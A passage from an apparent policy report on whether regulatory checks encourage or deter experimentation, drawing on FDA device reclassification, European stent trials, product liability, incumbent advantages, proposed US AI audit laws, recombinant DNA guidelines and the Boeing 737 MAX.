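| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
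| Firms submitting their first device of any type | 0.07 | +0.42 | no data | no data |
| Established device firms entering this type | 0.28 | +1.38 | no data | no data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Price of procedures using the device | $1,653 | +6% (uncertain) | $147 | −27% |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.7 (uncertain) | 0.07 | −0.7 (uncertain) |
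| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

"Uncertain" means that the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### From clinical evidence to equivalence

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140% and device submissions roughly quadrupled. The rise in patents was about 300% when measured against the other two comparison groups. Later patents cited the new patents two to three times as often as they cited earlier ones, and the new patents were worth twice as much on average. One of them, for a soft contact lens, was worth about $930 million by Rogers's measure, which uses the rise in the owner's share price when the patent is issued.

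The number of firms submitting devices also grew. For the average device type, a completely new firm submitted a device about once every fourteen years before a move and about once every two years afterwards. Firms with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for those with the most.

Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually. Some of the early submissions were probably for products that firms had already developed but not thought worth submitting, or were already selling in Europe. The gradual rise in patents suggests that firms also began new research.

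A lighter check led to more experiments, but this doesn't necessarily count against the claim, because a Class II device still faces a check. The FDA often moved a type of device down to Class II once it knew enough to write standards for it. For devices that block blood vessels, such as the coils surgeons use to stop bleeding, it took decades of experience to gather enough clinical information for performance standards. A shared, published standard then partly replaced each firm's own clinical trial. On this reading, the moves are evidence that cheaper shared verification increases experimentation, though Rogers's data can't separate the effect of the standards from the effect of dropping the trials.

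The safety results are less reassuring than Rogers's summary that severe events did not change systematically. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year in all three comparisons, from one every four years. Under the main method, the rise is statistically significant only in the preferred comparison, but under an alternative method it is significant in all three. Rogers's cost-benefit calculation includes about one additional death a year per device type, with a range from a slight decrease to an increase of more than two. It compares harm of about $11 million a year with gains of $32 million from new patents.

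More patients probably used these devices after the move, so each patient's risk may have stayed the same or fallen. Rogers could not check this because too few of the device types matched a procedure in the insurance records. It is therefore unclear whether each trial became more dangerous or there were just more trials, which is the most important question for risk compensation.

### From equivalence to registration

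The move from Class II to I had smaller effects on invention. Makers of Class I devices usually submit nothing, so Rogers can count patents but not devices. Patents clearly rise when the comparison group is device types that treat similar conditions or that moved later, but not in the preferred comparison. The rise almost disappears when only non-drug health patents are counted, but the number of patents more than doubles when a language model picks out the device patents.

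The effect on entry is clearer, as the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Prices of the medical procedures that use these devices fell by about 27% when a language model matched devices to procedures, and by about 13% when human coders did. The price data cover only 15 device types and begin just two years before the rule changes they are used to assess, so the direction of the price change is more certain than its size.

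The reported fall in injuries is more surprising. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than expected without the move. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, written about an earlier draft, gives a reason to doubt such figures. The FDA's database of injury reports expanded in the 1990s, adding reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993, and manufacturers in 1996, the year of the first large group of moves to Class I.

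A change in reporting can look like a change in safety. Suppose that one type of tubing injures 10 people every year and another injures 20. If the database records 1% of injuries, the two types have 0.1 and 0.2 reports a year and look almost equally safe. If it then starts to record half of all injuries, reports rise to 5 and 10 a year. If the FDA moved the first type to Class I in the year recording improved, comparing the two increases would suggest that the move prevented nearly 5 injuries a year, although it prevented none.

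The actual figures could contain an error of this kind. Reclassified types averaged 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, but the estimated fall is 1.8. The number can't fall below zero, so the estimate mostly measures how much less reports grew for these types than for others. Fiedler also notes that similar trends before 1996 offer little reassurance because the database held so few reports then.

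The 2025 version of the paper includes several checks in response. Reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, as did severe events per procedure for the 15 device types with insurance data. Starting around seven years after the move, recalls, which are hard to conceal, were about half as frequent as in the comparison group. But the recall records begin in 2000, after both large groups of moves, so nobody can compare recall rates from before the moves. Rogers accepts that the expansion of the database probably explains part of the large immediate fall. The checks make it unlikely that these devices became much more dangerous, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

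Fiedler is also unsure about the overall benefit. Rogers treats 80% of a patent's value as business taken from rivals and counts the other 20% as a gain to society. Fiedler asks whether 20% is the right share, and what happened to research costs and to the value of patents that firms would have filed anyway. He still accepts the main lesson about experimentation, that a device's class can strongly affect patents and entry.

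### The first applicant pays for the check

Approval can burden the boldest experiments most. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first firms to enter a new category of high-risk device spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in approval than the firms that followed. Earlier research on drugs had found a slight advantage in going first. Stern estimates that the delay for devices adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

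Regulators' need for time to understand a new technology explains little of the delay faced by the first device in a product category. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) uses the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses. The FDA approved the first one in 1984 and more than two dozen later. From 1997, design changes put some defibrillators into new product categories. The first devices in these categories still faced a delay, although the FDA already understood the technology.

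Regulators lacked an agreed way to judge device applications. Drug trials follow a standard sequence, but the evidence for a device can take many forms, and firms often learn what the FDA expects only after applying. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to help shrink enlarged hearts, believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took another three years and cost $30 million.

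The FDA sometimes publishes guidance that explains how it will evaluate a type of device. In 2008 it published guidance for drug-eluting stents, small mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug. By then manufacturers had applied for approval of five of these stents and received it for four. Across nine types of device, Stern found that approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after guidance appeared. Regulators also learn from each application they handle, so experience may account for some of the improvement.

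This makes guidance one of the few pieces of verification infrastructure whose benefit somebody has measured. With guidance, firms know in advance which evidence to collect, and regulators don't have to accept less of it. Without it, the first applicant bears much of the cost of working out the test, which competitors then use for free. Firms therefore have a reason to let somebody else go first, as in Keller and Rady's model, although here they are waiting for a procedure rather than news about the product.

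Small firms can least afford to go first. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. An approval process without clear criteria can therefore leave the number of products almost unchanged while shifting firms from new designs to imitations. Publishing the criteria before the first application would remove some of the disadvantage of going first, but regulators would have to know what to test for before they had seen the device.

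### Why doctors used tested stents more

The best evidence that checking encourages people to use a new technology comes from coronary stents in Europe and the United States between 2004 and 2013. The FDA required makers to show that a stent was both safe and effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. In the European Union, private certification bodies checked only safety. Grennan and Town report that, as a result, European doctors could choose among 39 stent models on average and American doctors among 11. Models that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. Of the models sold in Europe, 81% never entered the US market, but they accounted for only 23% of the stents European doctors used.

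European doctors also had less published evidence to guide them. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. The published trials of FDA-approved stents were 4.7 times as large.

Grennan and Town then look only at the European market, where doctors could use a stent while its US trial was still running. As the trial went on, the use of these stents became steadier and increased on average. Stents without a US trial showed neither change. The European rules were the same for both groups, so legal permission can't explain the difference.

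Trials can increase the use of new products because doctors are wary of uncertain quality. Suppose a doctor rates an established stent at 70. A new stent has an expected quality of 75, but its true quality could easily be 20 points higher or lower, and the doctor deducts half of that margin for the risk. The new stent then counts as 65, so the doctor keeps using the old one. If a trial confirms the 75 and narrows the margin to 6 points, the new stent counts as 72 and the doctor switches. Some trials find that a stent is worse than expected, but averaged over many stents, expected quality stays the same while the deduction for risk shrinks.

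Stents that entered US trials were better on average from the start, which could have made them more popular anyway. But the quality of both groups was about equally uncertain when they entered the European market, so doctors had as much to learn about the stents without trials. Grennan and Town also consider whether the normal spread of a new product could explain the pattern, and conclude that learning from the trials fits the data best.

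Here the check overcame the caution of buyers, rather than that of makers as in the claim. A maker confident in its product still can't sell it to doctors who doubt it, so information can raise the expected gain $G$ as well as reduce the expected loss. The earlier model leaves out this benefit because it assumes a check can only reduce the gain.

Doctors in Europe could try a larger choice of stents, but Grennan and Town found practically no learning from everyday use there, because nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to what happened to the patient.

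Grennan and Town estimated the best level of testing with a model that weighs better information against delay, higher costs and fewer products. The total benefit to buyers and makers was greatest when trials before release lasted at least six months longer than Europe required. Moving to that level would have raised the benefit in Europe by 5–8%. They could not distinguish US policy from the best one, and they kept this conclusion in the version published in 2020. The result supports approval rules that let fewer products through, because the information was worth more than the lost variety.

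Better monitoring after release would allow shorter trials beforehand. In the extreme case, where monitoring provides as much information as a trial and costs nothing, the estimated benefit rises by 19%. This approach resembles the combination of approval and later withdrawal that Henry and colleagues modelled, but it works only if the harm shows up in the records and is tolerable while the records accumulate.

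The European Union tightened its device rules in 2017. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the evidence that the resulting delays reduce innovation came largely from firms' own statements until 2026. A model published that year links delays to innovation through patents, which run from the date of filing, so a longer review leaves less time to sell the device under protection. In the model, three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%.

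### When lawsuits replace approval

Moving devices from Class II to Class I may have increased firms' liability for injuries as well as changing the approval process. In the 1990s, Class II clearance gave many firms substantial protection against injury lawsuits, a protection that Class I devices lacked. In the report's terms, the move both removed a gate and raised the firm's borne share.

Rogers argues that this greater exposure made the devices safer. Larger firms, which have more to lose in court, became more than 150% more likely to file a patent that mentions safety. Small firms, which can escape the largest claims through bankruptcy, responded less, and severe events involving their devices fell less. But in 1996 the Supreme Court weakened the protection of Class II devices from lawsuits. These firms would have become more exposed even if the FDA had not moved their devices, so it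 is hard to tell how much of the change came from the move.

In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. This change separates the two effects better because most of those types already had no protection against lawsuits. Severe events did not change significantly, and recalls stayed about the same for up to eight years. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years, compared with a statistically insignificant 13.7% rise in the first two years after the 1990s moves.

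This is the closest case in the evidence to removing a gate and changing nothing else. The result matches the model's prediction for a gate with a high fee and a low catch rate. The Institute of Medicine had concluded in 2011 that the Class II process was not sufficient to assure safety, which is consistent with a low catch rate. The result provides little evidence about the effect of removing a gate that catches most dangerous errors.

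Liability can also deter experiments. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits for US suppliers of the polymers used in implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other devices, while patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. A supplier that earns little from implants can avoid such lawsuits by not selling to implant makers, so even a maker willing to bear its own risk may be unable to get the material.

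Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found a similar effect among leading device firms. After lawsuits over a category of device, the firms sued and others in the same category introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow. Firms seem to have kept inventing but become more reluctant to release their inventions.

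These studies provide evidence from real firms for the first step of the claim, that fear of loss deters trials. Like insurance, legal protection for approved products could restore some of the lost trials even if it prevented no injuries.

### Old devices and new dangers

Relaxing a check seems to be safer when people have used the technology for longer. Rogers estimated how old each device type was when the FDA reclassified it, and compared this age with the change in the share of injury reports that were severe. For moves from Class III to II, the fitted share rises for types younger than about 30 years and falls for older ones. The estimates imply a rise of about 10 percentage points for a type that is 10 years old. For moves from Class II to I, the fitted change is zero at about 63 years.

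The pattern makes sense, since engineers and regulators learn over time how a device can fail and write standards to guard against those failures. But the first threshold comes from only 25 device types, and the second from a weak relationship that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. A language model also supplied many of the introduction dates, which agree only moderately well with the dates Rogers found by hand for the 25 types. The figures are too uncertain to serve as a rule, especially since the data include few cases in which a regulator relaxed the check on a new device early.

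The FDA puts very new devices into Class III because nobody yet knows their risks. It moved device types to a lower class only when it believed lighter rules would be enough, and none of the types Rogers studied from either class keeps a patient alive. Fiedler therefore thinks the results for moves from Class III to Class II are unlikely to apply to other Class III devices.

The harms were also limited in scope. In one typical report, a spinal implant broke inside a patient, who then needed another operation.

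Records like these probably wouldn't reveal a rare catastrophe even if the lighter rules had made one possible. Suppose each of the 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II had a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of causing a disaster that killed thousands of people. There would still be about an 89% chance of no such disaster in ten years, so the injury reports would most likely look the same as they do now.

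## Whether required checks protect established firms

When the FDA moved devices to a lower class, the firms with the least experience of its procedures increased their submissions most, so the stricter rules had probably been keeping some of them out. Counting trials can miss this kind of loss. In the boiler example, trials rose by half while three quarters of the firms closed. Firms with different histories tend to have different ideas, so fewer firms may run as many trials as before but test a narrower range of ideas.

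### How a gate favours incumbents

Most tests cost about the same however many units a firm sells. Suppose the government requires a safety test for electric heaters, at $1 million per model. An established firm that sells 500,000 heaters recovers the fee by adding $2 to the price, but an entrant that sells 20,000 has to add $50.

Experience with the process makes each later application cheaper. A firm that has taken ten models through the test knows which evidence the testers accept and employs people who have done the paperwork. An entrant has to pay to learn this, as the first applicants in new categories of medical device did.

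Some checks also require evidence that only an established firm has. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a payments company that can classify an unusual transaction faster and more accurately than a new rival because it has years of records of disputed charges and settled fraud cases. Records of near misses, and of why senior engineers blocked a release, are useful in the same way. A new firm can hire good engineers, but it still needs years to accumulate these records.

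Finally, incumbents can influence the standard itself. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill on the most advanced AI systems, would make large developers explain how their safety plans incorporate widely accepted industry practices. If today's leading developers established those practices, a newcomer with a different approach would start at a disadvantage. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, cites press reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the bill's provisions. Their support is weak evidence of self-dealing, since a large developer may simply prefer one federal law to fifty state laws.

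### How a trusted check helps newcomers

Entrants lack a reputation, and a check can partly replace one. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a heater they knew to be safe and nothing for an unsafe one. They have used the incumbent's products for years and think its new heater is 98% likely to be safe, but they give the entrant's heater only 60%. The test passes every safe heater and catches 90% of unsafe ones. Once the entrant's heater has passed, buyers should put the chance that it is safe at

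$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\times 0.1}\approx 94\%.$$

The same calculation for the incumbent gives 99.8%, so the test narrows the gap in trust from 38 percentage points to 6. If each heater costs $45 to make, and both firms' heaters are in fact safe, their profits per heater are:

| Test | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| None | $53.0 | $15.0 |
| Compulsory, fee of $1 million | $52.8 | −$1.3 |
| Compulsory, fee of $400,000 | $54.0 | $28.8 |
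| Compulsory, government pays | $54.8 | $48.8 |

At a fee of $1 million, the required test drives out the entrant and costs the incumbent almost nothing. Below about $675,000, the entrant is better off than without a test and would choose to take it even if it were voluntary. These figures do not include the effects of competition between the two firms. A trusted entrant would probably force the incumbent to lower its price, which gives the incumbent a reason to prefer the expensive test.

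Exempting small firms would return the entrant to a profit of $15. The exemption saves the fee but doesn't resolve buyers' doubts, so an affordable optional test can help small firms more. European doctors used some stents more as US trials progressed, which is evidence that buyers respond to such information.

Investors respond to supervision too. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in which firms could try new financial products on a limited number of real customers. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it, relative to firms that did not enter, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. The effect was stronger for smaller and younger firms, which investors know least about. A later version of the study also found that participants were more likely to survive and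 filed more patents.

The regulator chose the participants partly for their promise, so they might have done better than other firms anyway. Cornelli and co-authors therefore compared firms in early groups with firms the regulator admitted later. This removes lasting differences between firms good enough to enter and the rest. It can't fully remove differences in timing, because a firm may apply just when it is ready to grow. Participants also received advice and easier access to the regulator, so the check itself may account for only part of the gain. Some of the money they raised may have come from investors who would otherwise have funded firms outside the sandbox.

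### Verification as a barrier to competitors

Catalini and colleagues expect incumbents to gain a more lasting advantage as AI makes work cheaper to produce but not to check. In the core of their model, firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker's wage. The cost of verifying the result is

$$c_H=\frac{w\,t}{S},$$

where $w$ is the wage of the person who checks it, $t$ is how long it takes to learn whether the work was good, and $S$ is the stock of human experience. A firm verifies the work only if this cost is below its budget for checking.

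Suppose there are 100 tasks, ranked by how easy they are to automate, and firms can afford to verify 60 of them, spread evenly across the ranking. When machines can do the easiest 50, firms verify 30 and leave 20 unchecked. When machines can do all 100, firms verify 60 and leave 40 unchecked, even if the cost of checking stays the same. In the model, that cost also rises, because machines take over the routine work that gave people their experience. If experience halves, the cost of each check doubles.

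Catalini and colleagues prove that execution outgrows verification in their model, but the result depends heavily on their assumptions that computing power grows without limit and that verification is tied to human time. Machines that could check work reliably would close the gap. They reply that an AI checker is likely to share blind spots with the AI that did the work, but they represent this only as a penalty and don't estimate its size.

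Training more experts may not help either. In the core model, greater experience makes verification cheaper, but in an extension, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so verification becomes more expensive. The paper describes its extensions as sketches and leaves the full mathematics to a later version.

The claim about incumbents is even more speculative. It appears in the paper's advice to companies, and the core model doesn't include competition between old and new firms. One formula represents the advantage as a platform's record of past disputes, which lowers the cost of each new check. If that record made checking four times as efficient, a check that cost an entrant $20 would cost the incumbent $5. But Catalini and colleagues assume that such records help, and the formula doesn't show by how much. They also predict, again without data on entry, that regulated firms will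 be hard to displace once they have built checks that satisfy the regulator.

By the same argument, if the record of failures were public, the entrant's check would also cost $5. Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for certified data sets, registries of outcomes and common audit formats, because a firm that builds these bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. They add that when firms keep their failures private, other firms repeat the same errors. Publicly available AI models could also help, because outsiders could examine them without relying on the developer's word.

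An outside check can help a firm without a long record. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent. A certification company had estimated the agent's risks by attacking it in simulations, which gave insurers a basis for covering it. Catalini and colleagues treat the launch as early evidence that checking and insurance will merge. The launch fits the heater example just as well, since the insurers could rely on the test instead of decades of claims.

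Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to gather in a few firms rich enough to insure the work they approve. Entrants could then buy verification, but only from an oligopoly.

### Too few certifiers in Europe

Medical devices in the European Union are an example of what happens when there are too few checkers. Stricter device rules, adopted in 2017, began to apply in May 2021. For most devices above the lowest risk class, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private certification company that a national authority has approved. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates, according to figures the European Commission published. Another 22,793 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, three quarters of them in the last five months.

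The EU responded in March 2023 by extending manufacturers' deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. The extension covered devices that already had a certificate under the old rules, as long as the manufacturer did not significantly change their design or purpose. A new device still needed a certificate under the new rules before anyone could sell it.

The relief therefore protected old products from new ones. An incumbent's new device also had to wait, but the incumbent could keep selling its old ones, while a young firm with a single product had nothing to sell. The condition on design changes also gave manufacturers a reason not to improve their old devices. Pesticide makers in the 1980s had a similar advantage, because most pesticides on sale had gained approval before the rules became stricter.

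These figures measure the backlog and don't show how many firms gave up. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform that includes ending the fixed five-year limit on certificates. Notified bodies would then have fewer routine renewals and more time for new applications.

### Who checks the checkers

More certifiers would shorten the queue, but they would also compete for customers. Scholl, an AI policy researcher, warns in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that this competition would favour leniency. He is writing about proposed independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to assess AI developers.

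Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to rate how safe the bundles were. If one agency refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government had certified these agencies too, but the penalty for inaccurate ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival, whereas a strict agency lost business at once. Scholl also cites the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, who paid a fine of just $745,000. He adds that governments hesitate to close a large accounting firm because so few would remain.

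Buyers do not always correct the problem. The buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire would destroy their own property, but the buyer of an AI system may bear little of the harm it could do to other people, and may prefer a lenient assessor that lets the developer concentrate on features. In the earlier model of the testing laboratory, a firm that bore a tenth of the damage likewise preferred a laboratory that missed half of all disasters.

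Regulators could assign assessors at random, as some people proposed for credit ratings, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. But Scholl points out that random assignment would also remove the reward for inventing better tests, and that reward is the main argument for having a market in assessors.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, argues that such a market can work if all verifiers must meet one public standard and lose their licences when their assessments fail in practice. Fathom made this argument while welcoming H.R. 9925, not in reply to Scholl, but the threat of losing a licence addresses objections like his.

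How well this threat works depends on how often someone discovers a bad assessment. Suppose leniency keeps a client worth $5 million a year and the licence is worth $30 million. If leniency has a 2% chance of coming to light each year, the verifier's expected loss is $0.6 million a year, so leniency pays. The chance would have to exceed one in six to make leniency unprofitable. When the errors that matter are rare catastrophes, waiting for them can't expose leniency that often, but repeating a fifth of all assessments could, if the second assessor always spotted leniency.

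H.R. 9925 contains some of what this would require. Verifiers would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer couldn't suppress it. A new official at the Commerce Department could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one. The same official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified failed to meet the required level of safety, unless the verifier had found the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. A verifier could also lose its licence if technology had made its methods obsolete.

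The bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments. It also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The verifier's share of the losses would therefore be close to zero, and nearly all its incentive to be strict would have to come from its licence. Since only the very largest developers would have to hire these verifiers, a verifier might also depend on two or three clients, all of them established firms.

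Strict verifiers still need good tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that it is very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know about an AI system. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

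### How US laws and bills treat small developers

American lawmakers have tried to spare small AI developers the cost of audits by setting size thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits. H.R. 9925 was introduced in Congress on 23 July.

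Both SB 315 and H.R. 9925 apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Outside assessment then depends on size:

| Rule | Developers covered | What the outsider assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Yearly, from 2028 at the earliest |
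| H.R. 9925, "large" | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework, and internal controls | Yearly |
| H.R. 9925, "very large" | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months |

The two rules define "large" differently. A young laboratory that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and earned $100 million over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not under the Illinois rule. The bill's spending threshold keeps the cost of the audit small relative to the developer's budget. If an audit cost $3 million a year, a laboratory just above both of the bill's lower thresholds would spend less than 1% of its annual AI budget on it, but about 18% of its annual revenue.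 A developer just above the Illinois threshold would spend 0.6% of its revenue on the same audit.

Under H.R. 9925, a developer that has trained a model of this size but falls below the "large" tier would only have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors' June discussion draft would have required "large" developers to hire licensed verifiers, but the July bill requires this only of "very large" ones.

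The bill also provides for a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one would start a year after the government first licenses a verifier that has room for a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and any barriers to entering the market. Amuse on X still fears a bottleneck, with three qualified firms and a nine-month wait for everybody.

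The bill makes the assessment compulsory but doesn't make release depend on a favourable result, so the fear that it would protect established firms is partly misplaced. The verifier recommends corrections and the developer responds, but only an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release, and only if the risk of a catastrophe were imminent. A shortage of licensed verifiers would also affect the largest developers first, since only they have to hire one.

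The timing could still disadvantage newcomers. Developers already in the top tier would have a year to find a verifier. A developer that reached the top tier later would have 90 days, possibly when every verifier was busy, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it was late. A smaller developer that wanted a licensed verifier's assessment to win customers' trust would have to compete for the same few verifiers.

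Size thresholds also create a safety risk, because they can miss a dangerous model whose developer spends little. H.R. 9925 lets the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made a dangerous model much cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to bring its developer into a higher tier. The computing threshold has the opposite problem of covering too many developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would bring many smaller developers under at least the reporting rules.

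California lawmakers proposed regulating the assessors instead. As introduced in 2025, the bill SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so the bill would have spared small developers without needing a size threshold, but developers that could afford certification would have gained legal protection that others lacked. Another bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors for misconduct.

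Even existing laws leave questions about company size open. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), California still has to decide which companies to cover as it carries out SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September 2026 and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. If Congress passes the bill, it would override state rules on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law among the state laws it would override, so the first Illinois audits might never take place.

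No study has yet measured how these laws affect entry, and none could measure the effect of audits before 2028. Researchers might then compare developers just above the $500 million threshold with those just below it. But very few companies train models of this size, and those near the threshold might limit their sales to avoid crossing it.

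## Three cases in which work stopped until a check existed or was repaired

In 1974 biologists put off some of their own experiments, in 2019 governments grounded a new airliner, and in 2026 AI companies paused the training of their most capable models. Each time, the condition for resuming was that someone first build or repair a check. For each case, this section covers what stopped, what people built or repaired, what happened to the amount of experimentation afterwards, and what else could explain that outcome.

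If people stop work until a check exists, the fact that they resume once it does is weak evidence that the check increased experimentation, because the demand for the check caused the pause. The check led to extra experiments only if people would otherwise have stayed away longer or returned with more cautious projects.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that spliced DNA from one organism into another. They worried mainly that bacteria might gain new resistance to antibiotics or carry DNA from tumour viruses. The letter had no legal force, but scientists generally followed it.

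About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at an open bench (P1) to sealed cabinets in an isolated laboratory (P4), and separate levels for how weak the host bacteria had to be. Only the most worrying experiments needed rare and expensive facilities, which a single strict standard would have required for everyone. Biologists with harmless projects could therefore start almost at once.

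By the time Morone and Woodhouse wrote, researchers had run thousands of these experiments. The technique had also come into commercial use. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products based on it, opened in 1976, and US regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982. But scientists had invented the technique only in 1973, so the number of experiments would have grown enormously from almost nothing under nearly any rules. The growth therefore doesn't show whether the guidelines encouraged research or slowed it.

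In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert and his team wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria. The guidelines required P4 containment for this, so the team flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, where the attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated their material. A rival team working with Genentech had already succeeded that summer by building the gene chemically, which did not require such a laboratory. The containment requirement therefore delayed research and also pushed it towards a different method.

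Nobody has found any harm to health from the work, so sceptics conclude that the danger was probably very small and that the rules caused delay and paperwork for no benefit. James Watson later regretted signing the letter. In the earlier model, if the chance of catastrophe $q$ is close to zero, a check prevents almost no loss and any fee is too high. The sceptics' judgement of what the rules prevented is fair, but nobody at Asilomar knew $q$.

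The guidelines may also have increased the number of experiments by persuading outsiders to permit them, apart from any effect on scientists' own fears. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-containment work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, then allowed it under rules close to those of the NIH. Congress considered bills to regulate the research but passed none. It is plausible that biologists would have faced more local bans and a stricter federal law without credible rules to point to, but nobody can test this.

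A later experiment helped the NIH relax the rules. NIH scientists put the DNA of a virus that infects mice into bacteria and exposed mice to them, to see whether such bacteria could spread disease. They worked in a P4 laboratory in case the bacteria did. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not let it fly again until November 2020.

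In this case, a check already existed. Under delegated approval, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to assess designs on its behalf. This reduces the backlog that a small regulator would otherwise cause, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. But they also work for the company seeking approval. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that trust between Boeing and the FAA had become "a substitute for independent verification".

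The fault lay in MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upwards. Boeing originally intended it to act only in rare situations. During development, engineers gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor. Somebody assessed each change as acceptable, but no single approval covered the combined danger. When a sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

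A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated, and its final report of September 2020 describes several warnings that went unheeded. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years, or one every three years, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

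Barkett and colleagues explain such failures by the *normalisation of deviance*, a term from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. An organisation breaks a safety norm, no accident follows, and the breach gradually becomes normal. But a period without accidents is poor evidence of safety. A design that causes one crash every two years on average still has a 61% chance of no crash in its first year. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because they ended in disaster, and they accept that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly.

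Stronger incentives would probably not have preserved the check, because Boeing bore a large share of the damage. The grounding cost it roughly $20 billion. Boeing resembled the firm in the earlier model that bears the damage but badly underestimates its likelihood.

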